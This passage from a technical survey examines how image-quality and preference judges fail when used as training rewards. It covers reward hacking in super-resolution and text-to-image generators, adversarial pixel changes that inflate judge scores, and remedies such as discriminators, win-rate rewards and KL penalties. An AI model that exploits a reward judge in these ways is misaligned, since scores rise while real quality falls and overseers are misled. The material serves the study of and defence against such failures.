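In this model the chosen image is still better than average, so best-of-N helps, but by less than the score implies. Training can do worse because it changes the generator, whose images drift away from those used to measure r. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, while a typical rating dataset has thousands of images. Most possible images are unlike any in the dataset, so human ratings don't constrain how the judge scores them. The judge still gives them scores, and the optimiser adjusts the generator to increase those scores.

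In *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a flawed photograph to maximise its score from LIQE, one of the more accurate no-reference judges. The score rose, but the texture and colour became visibly distorted and the photograph looked worse. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, had already reported the same problem with four other no-reference judges.

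### What keeps the search near a sensible image

A full-reference judge gives the original photograph the best possible score, so an optimiser that keeps improving the score should eventually reach that photograph. A no-reference judge has no original to compare against, and its highest-scoring image could be almost anything. Only the starting image, the range of images the generator can produce, or an added penalty such as the KL term keeps the search near a sensible picture.

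Training against a judge reliably leads to the original image only if no other image also gets a perfect score. Learned judges compare features, and computing features can discard information. Suppose a judge averages each block of four pixels before comparing two images. Four pixels of brightness 100 have the same average as a checkerboard of 0, 200, 200 and 0. If the original is a plain grey wall of brightness 100, this judge would give a perfect score to a copy covered in that checkerboard. Neural networks lose information in a similar way when they shrink their feature maps or replace negative values with zero.

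Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, tested 17 full-reference judges as optimization targets. They started from random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to bring the image closer to the original by the judge's measure. The score improved substantially for every judge. DISTS, MS-SSIM (a multi-scale version of SSIM) and two other judges recovered the original. All four use injective mappings, which never send two different images to the same features. Many of the other judges produced an image that looked worse than the starting one.

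Injectivity is not enough for training a restoration network, however. In the recovery test, the optimiser can set every pixel freely, so it can reach the original. A super-resolution network can't, because its small input no longer contains the fine detail. It can only produce an imperfect image, and how the judge ranks imperfect images determines which one. For example, the mean absolute error between pixels (MAE) is injective, but a network that minimises it produces a blurry image, something like an average of all the plausible originals.

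### Eleven judges used to train networks

Ding and colleagues then used ten of these judges, plus MAE, to train 44 networks for denoising, deblurring, fourfold super-resolution and compression. Each network trained on MAE first and then on its assigned judge. Twenty-five people compared pairs of outputs for 20 test photographs, with the original shown between the two.

The optimisation worked in 43 of the 44 cases, in that the network trained on a judge got the best score from that judge. But people preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS for deblurring, super-resolution and compression, and those trained on MS-SSIM and MAE for denoising. MS-SSIM agrees with people far better than MAE does on standard datasets, but its advantage as a training loss was not statistically significant in any of the four tasks. Many of the other judges did worse than MAE as training losses.

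Ding and colleagues also tested how well the judges predicted people's choices between the networks' outputs. The table compares these results with the judges' SRCC on TID2013, a dataset of 3,000 images made by damaging 25 photographs in conventional ways. The other columns give the average share of people who agreed with the judge's choice, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Judge | SRCC on TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
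|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 0.522 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.834 |

VSI, which gives extra weight to the parts of an image that attract attention, had the highest SRCC of the five judges on TID2013 but did little better than guessing on the networks' outputs. LPIPS had the lowest SRCC on TID2013 but was among the best judges on the networks' outputs, and it was one of the two best training losses in three of the four tasks.

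Part of VSI's poor result comes from the test's design, because every judge favours the network trained on it, and its result worsens if people dislike that network's images. But each network appears in only 10 of the 55 possible pairings, so VSI must have misjudged other networks' outputs too. Ding and colleagues suggest that the same distortions can fool judges of similar design.

The flaws in the outputs often matched something the judge did not measure. VSI, FSIM and GMSD rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and networks trained on them produced ringing, the false outlines that run parallel to real edges. GMSD also ignores local brightness, and networks trained on it produced denoised images that were too dark. Training on VIF tended to exaggerate contrast. Networks trained on MAD, which summarises an image with a limited set of statistics, scattered white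 dots over their outputs. Ding and colleagues caution that the flaws also depend on the network and how it was trained.

### A random network as a training loss

In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the LIQE team) asked whether a more accurate judge makes a better training loss. They built six full-reference judges with the DISTS formula, each computing features with a different network, or backbone. Five backbones were already trained on other tasks. The sixth was a copy of VGG-16, an older image classifier, with fixed random weights, so it had learned nothing.

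Each judge was used to train SwinIR, a super-resolution network, to enlarge photographs fourfold. SwinIR trained for 100,000 steps on pixel error, then for 400,000 steps with the judge as the training signal. Four no-reference judges, MANIQA, LIQE, DeQA and VisualQuality-R1, scored the images from 1 to 100. Their average score was 51.98 for SwinIR trained on pixel error alone and 64.36 for the original photographs.

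| Backbone | SRCC as a judge (average of four datasets) | Output score, judge as only loss | Output score, judge plus adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

Random VGG-16 was the least accurate judge, but as the only loss it did better than four of the five trained backbones. CLIP-ViT did worse than pixel error alone. Trained VGG-16, however, was both the most accurate judge and the best when used as the only loss. The rank correlation between the first two columns of numbers is 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with six judges. The experiment shows that a more accurate judge can be a worse loss, but not how often this happens.

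Information lost in the mapping cannot be the whole explanation, because the team designed all six judges to be injective. One possible explanation is that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore detail that doesn't help with that task, while a random network hasn't learned to ignore any particular detail. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Scores from judges instead of people

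No people rated SwinIR's outputs, and the scores from the four judge models often conflicted. LIQE scored the CLIP-ViT version slightly higher than the VGG-16 version (59.02 vs. 58.30), while MANIQA scored it much lower (28.02 vs. 54.03). LIQE is based on CLIP, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the CLIP-ViT loss. The ranking of the losses therefore depends partly on which judges are used.

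The study doesn't show that people would rank the outputs in the same order. CLIP-ViT's poor result is probably real, because the gap is large and the transformer backbones, including CLIP-ViT, tended to produce visible streaks in fine textures. The four judges are also more reliable for SwinIR than for diffusion models, where most judges agree much less with people. However, the random network's 0.14-point lead over Swin-T isn't meaningful without human ratings. Ding and colleagues' older experiment is better evidence that a judge's accuracy on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good training loss, because people compared the results.

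### Adding an adversarial loss

The last column of the table comes from training with a second network, called a discriminator. It learns to tell SwinIR's outputs from real photographs, while SwinIR learns to make them harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues' full objective is

loss = 0.01 · pixel error + 1 · judge's distance + 0.005 · adversarial loss

though the figures in the table come from training without the pixel error.

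A fixed judge fails to detect the same flaws throughout training, and the discriminator can help because it keeps learning. If SwinIR starts to produce a checkerboard pattern that the judge does not penalise, the discriminator can learn to recognise fakes by that pattern and penalise SwinIR for it. Some text-to-image systems apply the same principle by updating the reward during training.

With the adversarial loss, the five trained backbones finished within half a point of one another, at about 62, so the choice among them hardly mattered. But the version with the random network worsened from 57.99 to 55.71. The discriminator apparently isn't enough without a reasonably accurate judge.

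Zhang and colleagues' example images support the improvement, as the checkerboard pattern visible with the VGG-16 loss alone largely disappears. The scores for VGG-16 are less consistent: LIQE's rose from 58.30 to 66.76, which accounts for most of the gain in the average, while VisualQuality-R1's barely changed and DeQA's fell from 64.04 to 62.04. If removing the checkerboard made the images better, DeQA's score did not reflect it. LIQE's scores may be too high, since they were higher for the outputs for three of the trained backbones than for the original photographs. The apparent agreement at 62 therefore also needs to be checked against human ratings.

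A discriminator that works well in training can be a poor judge. Zhang and colleagues trained new full-reference judges starting from ResNet-50 discriminators used in super-resolution training. These judges reached an average SRCC of 0.662, compared with 0.667 when they started from random weights and 0.810 when they started from a network trained to classify photographs. Ding and colleagues found that a discriminator's output had an SRCC of only 0.366 on LIVE, a standard dataset of damaged photographs. This makes sense because a discriminator only has to separate one network's current outputs from real photographs, and never has to rank blur against noise.

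Discriminators that score each patch of the image separately did slightly better than those that score the whole image, averaging 62.61 against 62.09 for VGG-16. Training with a transformer discriminator collapsed when the adversarial loss had a larger weight.

Ding and colleagues tried a similar combination in 2020, retraining the deblurring network DeblurGAN-v2 on DISTS plus a small adversarial loss. Its average DISTS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.18, as expected when DISTS was the training target. The two example images they show have sharper edges and stronger contrast, but they did not test this combination with people.

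### Small changes that people cannot see

The ringing and white dots are large flaws that a judge fails to penalise. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and change its score greatly when the image hardly changes. In their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues searched for such cases by maximising

−D(x, x₀) + λ · (f(x) − q₀)²

where x₀ is the starting image, q₀ is its MOS, x is the altered image and f is the no-reference judge under test. D is a full-reference measure of how different the two images look. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the judge's score away from the human rating, either up or down. A larger λ allows a more visible change.

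No formula reliably predicts which changes people will notice, so the team asked 15 people. The team made 32 versions of each starting image with different values of λ, and showed people each version and the original for one second each. Of the versions that people failed to tell from the original at least 75% of the time, the team kept the one that changed the score most.

The test covered four judges: BRISQUE, which uses hand-designed statistics; CORNIA, which uses features learned from image patches; and two neural networks, Ma19 and UNIQUE. All four had an SRCC of about 0.9 or higher before the test. On a set of twelve starting images and their twelve altered versions, the SRCC fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. The sample is small, but the drop is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. UNIQUE, which is the largest network and was trained on six datasets of human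 ratings, had the least stable scores.

Images altered to fool one judge usually didn't fool the others, whose SRCC stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. This gives limited support for combining several judges in a reward, because each altered image targeted only one judge. Training on a combined score would favour changes that fool all the judges at once, and Ding and colleagues' results suggest that similar judges share weaknesses.

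How much this matters for training probably depends on the method. ReFL and DRaFT use the judge's gradient, which Zhang and colleagues also used to find their alterations. GRPO doesn't, so it is less likely to produce a precise pattern of tiny pixel changes, but it can more easily learn a broad shortcut, such as brighter colours. This is only a guess, because the 2022 experiment did not train any generator.

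Newer judges have the same weakness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 750 AI-generated images. Small crafted changes to the images raised scores under all six scoring procedures, by 0.7 to 35.6 points out of 100. These procedures mostly score whether an image matches its prompt, so they test something different from a judge like Q-Align.

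Wang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels and treat the change as imperceptible. The same limit left visible noise in an example in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper, so some of these images may have looked slightly worse while scoring higher. Wang and colleagues also found that blurring the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores by up to 12 points, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's by less than 2 points and raised one slightly. If a judge's scores barely change with blur, training a generator on them does little to discourage blurry images.

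Researchers are designing judges to resist small changes, as in *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) and *BiRQA* (2026). *FS-IQA* (2025) uses certified smoothing, a family of methods that average a network's output over random noise to prove a limit on how much a small change to the image can shift that output. Such a limit would help against invisible changes but would do little about ringing or white dots, since training can alter an image far more than that.

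### Judges in a constrained search

The 2024 paper from largely the same team suggests that a no-reference judge can guide image enhancement without withstanding these small changes, although Zhang and colleagues had argued in 2022 that it would have to withstand them first. In the 2024 work, they converted each photograph into the noise from which a diffusion model would generate it, and adjusted that noise instead of the pixels. Every candidate image had to pass through the diffusion model, which makes arbitrary pixel patterns harder to produce. A second term kept a heavily shrunken copy of the result close to an equally shrunken copy of the original photograph, which preserved the overall content but left fine detail free to change.

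One study tried eight no-reference judges as targets on 500 photographs and had 25 people compare the results in pairs. UNIQUE, the least stable judge in 2022, came third, behind LIQE and MUSIQ. A judge whose scores are vulnerable to invisible changes can therefore still serve as a target when something else restricts the search.

More accurate judges tended to be better targets, but there were exceptions. The judges' ranking by SRCC on SPAQ had a rank correlation of 0.62 with their ranking by people's preferences among the results. LIQE was first in both. CLIP-IQA+, a trained version of CLIP-IQA, was second in accuracy but sixth as a target, while HyperIQA was seventh in accuracy and fourth as a target. The fitted preference scores imply that people would choose HyperIQA's result over CLIP-IQA+'s about 80% of the time. This may overstate the difference on typical photographs, because the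 team chose test images on which the two results differed most.

CLIP-IQA+ did poorly because optimising for it produced very few visible changes, which does no harm to a good photograph but doesn't improve a bad one. A judge whose score gives the optimiser no useful direction can be a poor target even if it doesn't damage images.

The results depended heavily on the constraints. When the team maximised LIQE without the term that kept the result close to the photograph, the colours drifted. When they removed ControlNet, the component that conditions the diffusion model on the input photograph, the results became over-smoothed and cartoon-like, with invented content.

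## What text-to-image models do when trained on preference and quality scores

Training a text-to-image model can raise the score by changing the colours, the composition or even the number of limbs, because the prompt leaves most of the picture open. A restoration network has less freedom because its output should stay close to the damaged photograph it starts from. All the results below are for AI-generated images.

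### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator on several rewards to compare the effects. They chose Janus-Pro, which doesn't remove noise but builds an image token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. Its smaller version, with about a billion parameters (1B), trained for roughly 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, the preference model
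- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Eight scores were tracked during training, including several that no run used as a reward. Each reward raised its own score and closely related ones, but often lowered the rest. Training on the detector or ORM raised prompt-matching scores, while HPS, DeQA and the aesthetic score fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The HPS run's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Three broader measures, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

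The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and later oversaturated pictures in which objects were often misplaced or badly drawn. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, which probably makes the object easier to recognise. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

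### How judges score a duplicated limb

To test whether the judges penalise such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt. Human annotators labelled one image in each pair clean and the other flawed. Comparing images from the same prompt is closer to how GRPO uses a judge than measuring correlation over unrelated images. A tie counts as half a correct answer in the accuracy score.

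| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

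Random guessing would usually get between 87 and 115 pairs right. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test provides no evidence that they detect these flaws. MANIQA and the aesthetic score fall below it, so training on either would tend to reinforce the flawed image. DeQA and MANIQA were trained on images that began as photographs, in which blur is common but extra limbs are not. That could explain their results but not those of HPS, which was trained on people's choices between generated images.

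ORM, UnifiedReward (a multimodal language model that scores both quality and prompt match) and the detector fail in different ways. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. In GRPO, images with equal scores get equal advantages, so the detector usually provides no training signal against a duplicated limb.

This may explain why adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the artifacts. When the detector gives both images in a pair the same score, HPS alone determines which one the combined reward favours. If HPS is as unreliable on those pairs as it is overall, the combined reward is close to chance on about 70% of them.

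### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an extra judge called ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model, and asks it whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues list RewardDance, a 2025 system for scaling up reward models, with Q-Align and DeQA among the judges that also use such probabilities. ArtifactReward differs in that nobody retrains the model. Only the wording of the question changes, through automatic prompt optimisation:

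1. Start with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts.
2. Run it on labelled images and collect the wrong answers.
3. Have a language model reflect on those errors and rewrite the question.
4. Keep the few versions that give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeat.

In Hong and colleagues' example of a final version, the model is asked about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and told to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

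The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 labelled images and tested it on 202 pairs, but they don't state that they kept the two sets apart, so some test images may have shaped the question. Any overlap probably inflates the result less than it would for a judge with retrained weights, because a few dozen words can't store hundreds of images. But the search kept whichever wording worked best on its tuning images, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

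### Whether HPS training made the images worse

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, scored the images for realism and aesthetics, so the scores are not human ratings. The table includes the larger 7B version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
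|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

Training on HPS alone raised the small model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that HPS training made its images less realistic. The 7B model's realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475, consistent with the claim. One plausible reason for the difference is that the small model's images were so poor that training on anything resembling human preference improved them, while the larger model's images were realistic enough for the training to make them worse. Two models are too few to establish this.

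The artifacts may have been there from the start. None of the original rewards noticeably raised ArtifactReward's score during training. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that also uses a multimodal model to score how faithful images are to reality, HPS training barely changed the result, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one. HPS training seems to have made the images more colourful without fixing the generator's structural flaws. This still counts as reward hacking under the wider definition, at least for anatomy and geometry, because the HPS score rose while that part of quality did not improve.

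Adding ArtifactReward raised the EvalAlign scores to 0.930 and 1.068 and clearly improved realism on WISE. The gains are large and appear under every reward Hong and colleagues tried. Aesthetics fell compared with HPS alone, which they attribute to weaker colours. However, ArtifactReward and the benchmarks all rely on multimodal language models, which may miss the same flaws. Human raters would give a better test of how much the images improved.

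### Near-equal scores and win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, give a different explanation of reward hacking, based on the arithmetic of GRPO. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, on scores from HPSv2 or UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but around step 160 image quality began to collapse and the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

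GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns tiny score differences between similar images into large advantages. This effect has been called "illusory advantage". For example, scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A judge that sees two images at once compares every pair in the group, and the reward for image i is

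w_i = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates run from 0 to 1, so they vary more within a group than raw scores do and leave less noise to amplify.

That argument is incomplete, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and these normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again. For evenly spaced scores, nothing has changed. The difference appears when the spacing is uneven:

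| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.320 | −0.64, −0.58, −0.52, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Win rates therefore limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, the size Wang and colleagues used, an image far ahead of the others can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from scores, but only 1.53 from the win rates of a clear ranking. This cap helps when an image scores far above its group by exploiting a weakness in the judge, but it also gives less credit to an image that really is far better.

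Win rates do not solve the problem of equally good images. Comparing eight images in pairs takes 28 comparisons. If every comparison has a winner, the images average 3.5 wins each, so they can't all have the same number of wins and there is always a difference for GRPO to amplify. Random choices do little lasting damage, because they favour different images each time and roughly cancel out. But even a small bias adds up if it is consistent. A judge that always picks the darker of two otherwise equal images would push the generator towards darkness at full strength, whether the reward is a win rate or a score.

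Wang and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from that of the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, measures how accurately images follow detailed prompts. The other columns give scores from judges that none of these runs used for training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
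| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points. Win rates account for 0.70 of those points, and the other 5.14 come from the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because their example images drift much less towards the dark style once win rates replace scores. Win rates may limit the style drift while the better judge improves prompt following, but the evidence on style consists only of example images.

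The last three columns are more worrying than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues show that HPSv2 training led to oversaturated images, yet the resulting model scores higher than the untrained one on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. The model with the dark style exceeds the untrained one by even more. These scores were meant to be an independent check on quality, but they were higher for the models with visible defects. Pref-GRPO's lead on them is therefore weak evidence that its images look better.

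Its lead on UniGenBench is better supported. The benchmark uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer specific questions about each image, and on a sample of 400, Gemini's answers matched those of the majority of five people 83% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise results at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This shows that training tolerates random mistakes, which mostly cancel out, but it doesn't test the effect of a consistent bias. Pairwise comparisons took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 for scores. With groups of 16, they took 22 seconds, compared with 5 for scores.

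### Retraining the judge along the way

Adv-GRPO, the method Mao and colleagues propose, changes the judge when the generator appears to be exploiting it. The method needs reference images, and they produced eight for each prompt with Qwen-Image, a newer generator. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The generator trains with GRPO on the judge's scores, while the system compares the average score of its images with the average score of the references.
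2. If the generated images score higher, the system treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the judge to separate the two sets.

In the second step, the judge minimises

loss = −E[log R(x_ref)] − E[log(1 − R(x_gen))]

where R is the judge's score, x_ref is a reference image and x_gen is a generated one. This is the same principle as the discriminator in super-resolution training, except that the judge starts as a preference model. With PickScore, Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of the part that processes images.

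The trigger is imperfect because, as Mao and colleagues observe, existing judges give many good reference images low scores. A generator could therefore outscore the references by making good images that the judge scores correctly, and retraining would then lower the scores of those images too. The references also set the standard, so a generator that surpassed Qwen-Image in some respect would not be rewarded for it.

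Ordinary GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, while Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78. People clearly preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality, so models with similar gains in PickScore can still differ in image quality.

Mao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and reached a PickScore of only 21.84 with it, whereas Liu and colleagues had found almost no loss. Different settings may explain the contradiction. A stronger penalty permits less change, and the 1,000 iterations that Mao and colleagues used may be too few for a penalised run to match an unpenalised one. Mao and colleagues add that too small a penalty fails to prevent reward hacking.

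Retraining the reward isn't possible when it is a fixed rule, such as the accuracy of written text in the image, as read by a text-recognition program. When training on text accuracy, the researchers added a second reward for similarity to a reference image, measured with CLIP. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary GRPO.

A further version replaced the preference model with a small classifier trained to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier runs on features from DINOv2, a network that learned image features without labels and was kept frozen here. It scores the whole image and a random selection of patches, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training on this reward raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right colours and positions, from 0.61 to 0.69. PickScore rose only slightly, from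 21.70 to 21.90.

The gain in text accuracy may come mostly from the reference images, since supervised fine-tuning, presumably on the same images, reached 0.68. Mao and colleagues report that people preferred the version trained with the DINOv2 reward to the fine-tuned one.

### Combining and rounding rewards

Most recent systems combine several rewards in the hope that one judge will catch flaws another misses. This helped only partly in the experiments above. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised Wang and colleagues' UniGenBench result from 58.77 to 61.81, barely above the untrained model, and some oversaturation remained. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and text accuracy together, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below where it started. The generator's reward apparently rose because the text improved, while the rest of the image did not.

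In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined more judges than either. They trained LlamaGen, another generator that builds images token by token, on the sum of three rewards: CLIP plus HPSv2 for match to the prompt, MANIQA for image quality, and a small multimodal language model for realism. To discourage reward hacking, they also added versions of the CLIP and HPSv2 scores rounded to 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

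Rounding is meant to remove the reward for tiny improvements. An image that gains 0.001 on HPSv2 usually stays in the same band and gets the same rounded score. But Yuan and colleagues also kept the original continuous scores in the sum. If every image in a group falls in the same band, the rounded score adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average, so the continuous differences count as they did before. Rounding can still matter when a group's images fall in two bands, because it adds to the reward for reaching the higher one.

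Yuan and colleagues did not test training without the rounded scores, so the benefit of rounded scores is unknown. Reward hacking still occurred. The reward kept rising while the results got worse, so they used checkpoints from early in training, at step 100 for generation from category labels and step 300 for generation from text prompts. Stopping early is a simple remedy, but it requires a measure of quality that hacking hasn't distorted.

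Their tests with one reward removed show how easily the wrong measure could mislead. The table gives results for text prompts.

| Training reward | GenEval | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306 | 0.153 | −1.784 | 0.737 |
| Without CLIP and HPSv2 | 0.225 | 0.203 | −0.805 | 0.767 |
| Without MANIQA | 0.254 | 0.206 | −0.726 | 0.769 |
| Without the realism reward | 0.260 | 0.209 | −0.683 | 0.770 |
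| All three rewards | 0.324 | 0.208 | −0.712 | 0.769 |

The three preference models scored every trained version almost the same, and well above the untrained generator. On GenEval, which checks objects with a detector, only the version trained with all three rewards beat the untrained generator. The others became worse at drawing what the prompt described, but their preference scores did not reflect this.

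The full combination of judges did best on GenEval, which supports using several. But one of them, MANIQA, gave the flawed image the higher score in 60% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Adding judges protects against duplicated limbs only if at least one judge penalises them.

### Loss of variety

A generator can also raise its average score by making the same kind of picture every time. If image x has probability p(x) and score r(x), the average reward is

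Σ p(x) · r(x)

and it is highest when all the probability goes to the top-scoring image. The KL penalty softens this. In theory, the best generator under a penalty of strength β has

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p_ref is the original generator. Suppose that it produces two styles equally often, and that one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the favoured style becomes 2.7 times as common as the other. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as common. Real training stops before this point, and GRPO also rescales the scores, but the pressure is in the same direction. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) likewise concludes that scoring each image separately drives a generator towards one dominant type. Its examples include nearly identical characters seen from similar angles.

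Yuan and colleagues measured the loss on LlamaGen, which generated images from ImageNet's category labels. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's output covers. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

| Training | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.46 | 5.46 |
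| With KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.40 | 5.91 |
| Without KL penalty | 0.88 | 0.32 | 7.83 |

Individual images became slightly more realistic, but the range of images narrowed. The penalty prevented a little over half of the loss in recall. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that images took on a single style without the penalty. *DiverseGRPO* argues that the usual penalty also fails to account for how much the early denoising steps matter for variety.

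*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking. It argues that work on reward hacking has focused on image quality, and introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure variety directly.

Another solution is to score a batch of images as a whole. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this with a reward for diversity and fairness. Since nobody can compute the generator's full distribution of images, the method estimates it from each small training batch and gives every image in the batch the same reward. A batch of near-identical portraits can then get a low reward even if each portrait would score well alone. However, a shared reward gives little information about which images helped, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the generator's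 distribution.

Measures such as FID normally need tens of thousands of images, far too many to generate for every update. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) uses a "subset-replace strategy", which replaces part of a set of images instead of generating a new set each time. Fine-tuning the SiT generator this way lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 and a similar distance based on DINOv2 features from 230.39 to 164.88.

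Those are large improvements. Training on single-image scores usually makes FID worse, as it did for LlamaGen. The same reward had much less effect when the researchers used it to choose how to merge versions of a finished model. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for one generator and from 2.57 to 2.52 for another.

A distribution-level reward is still a proxy for image quality. FID measures how closely a set of images resembles a reference set in one network's features, and a generator could improve its FID without people noticing any difference. FID also doesn't check whether an image follows its prompt, so a text-to-image system would need a second reward for that.

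### Images with more detail than the prompt mentions

The failures described so far come from scores that are too high. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that preference models also score some good images too low. A short prompt such as "a dog" doesn't specify the light, the background or the texture of the fur. A judge that measures how closely the image and the text correspond penalizes the image for every detail the prompt doesn't mention.

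They make the argument with a rough formula for CLIP's score:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Here v is the image, t is the text, I(v; t) is the information they share, and I(v) and I(t) are the information in each. Once an image shows everything in the prompt, extra detail raises I(v) without raising I(v; t), so the score falls. The formula describes a tendency in CLIP's scores, not how CLIP computes them.

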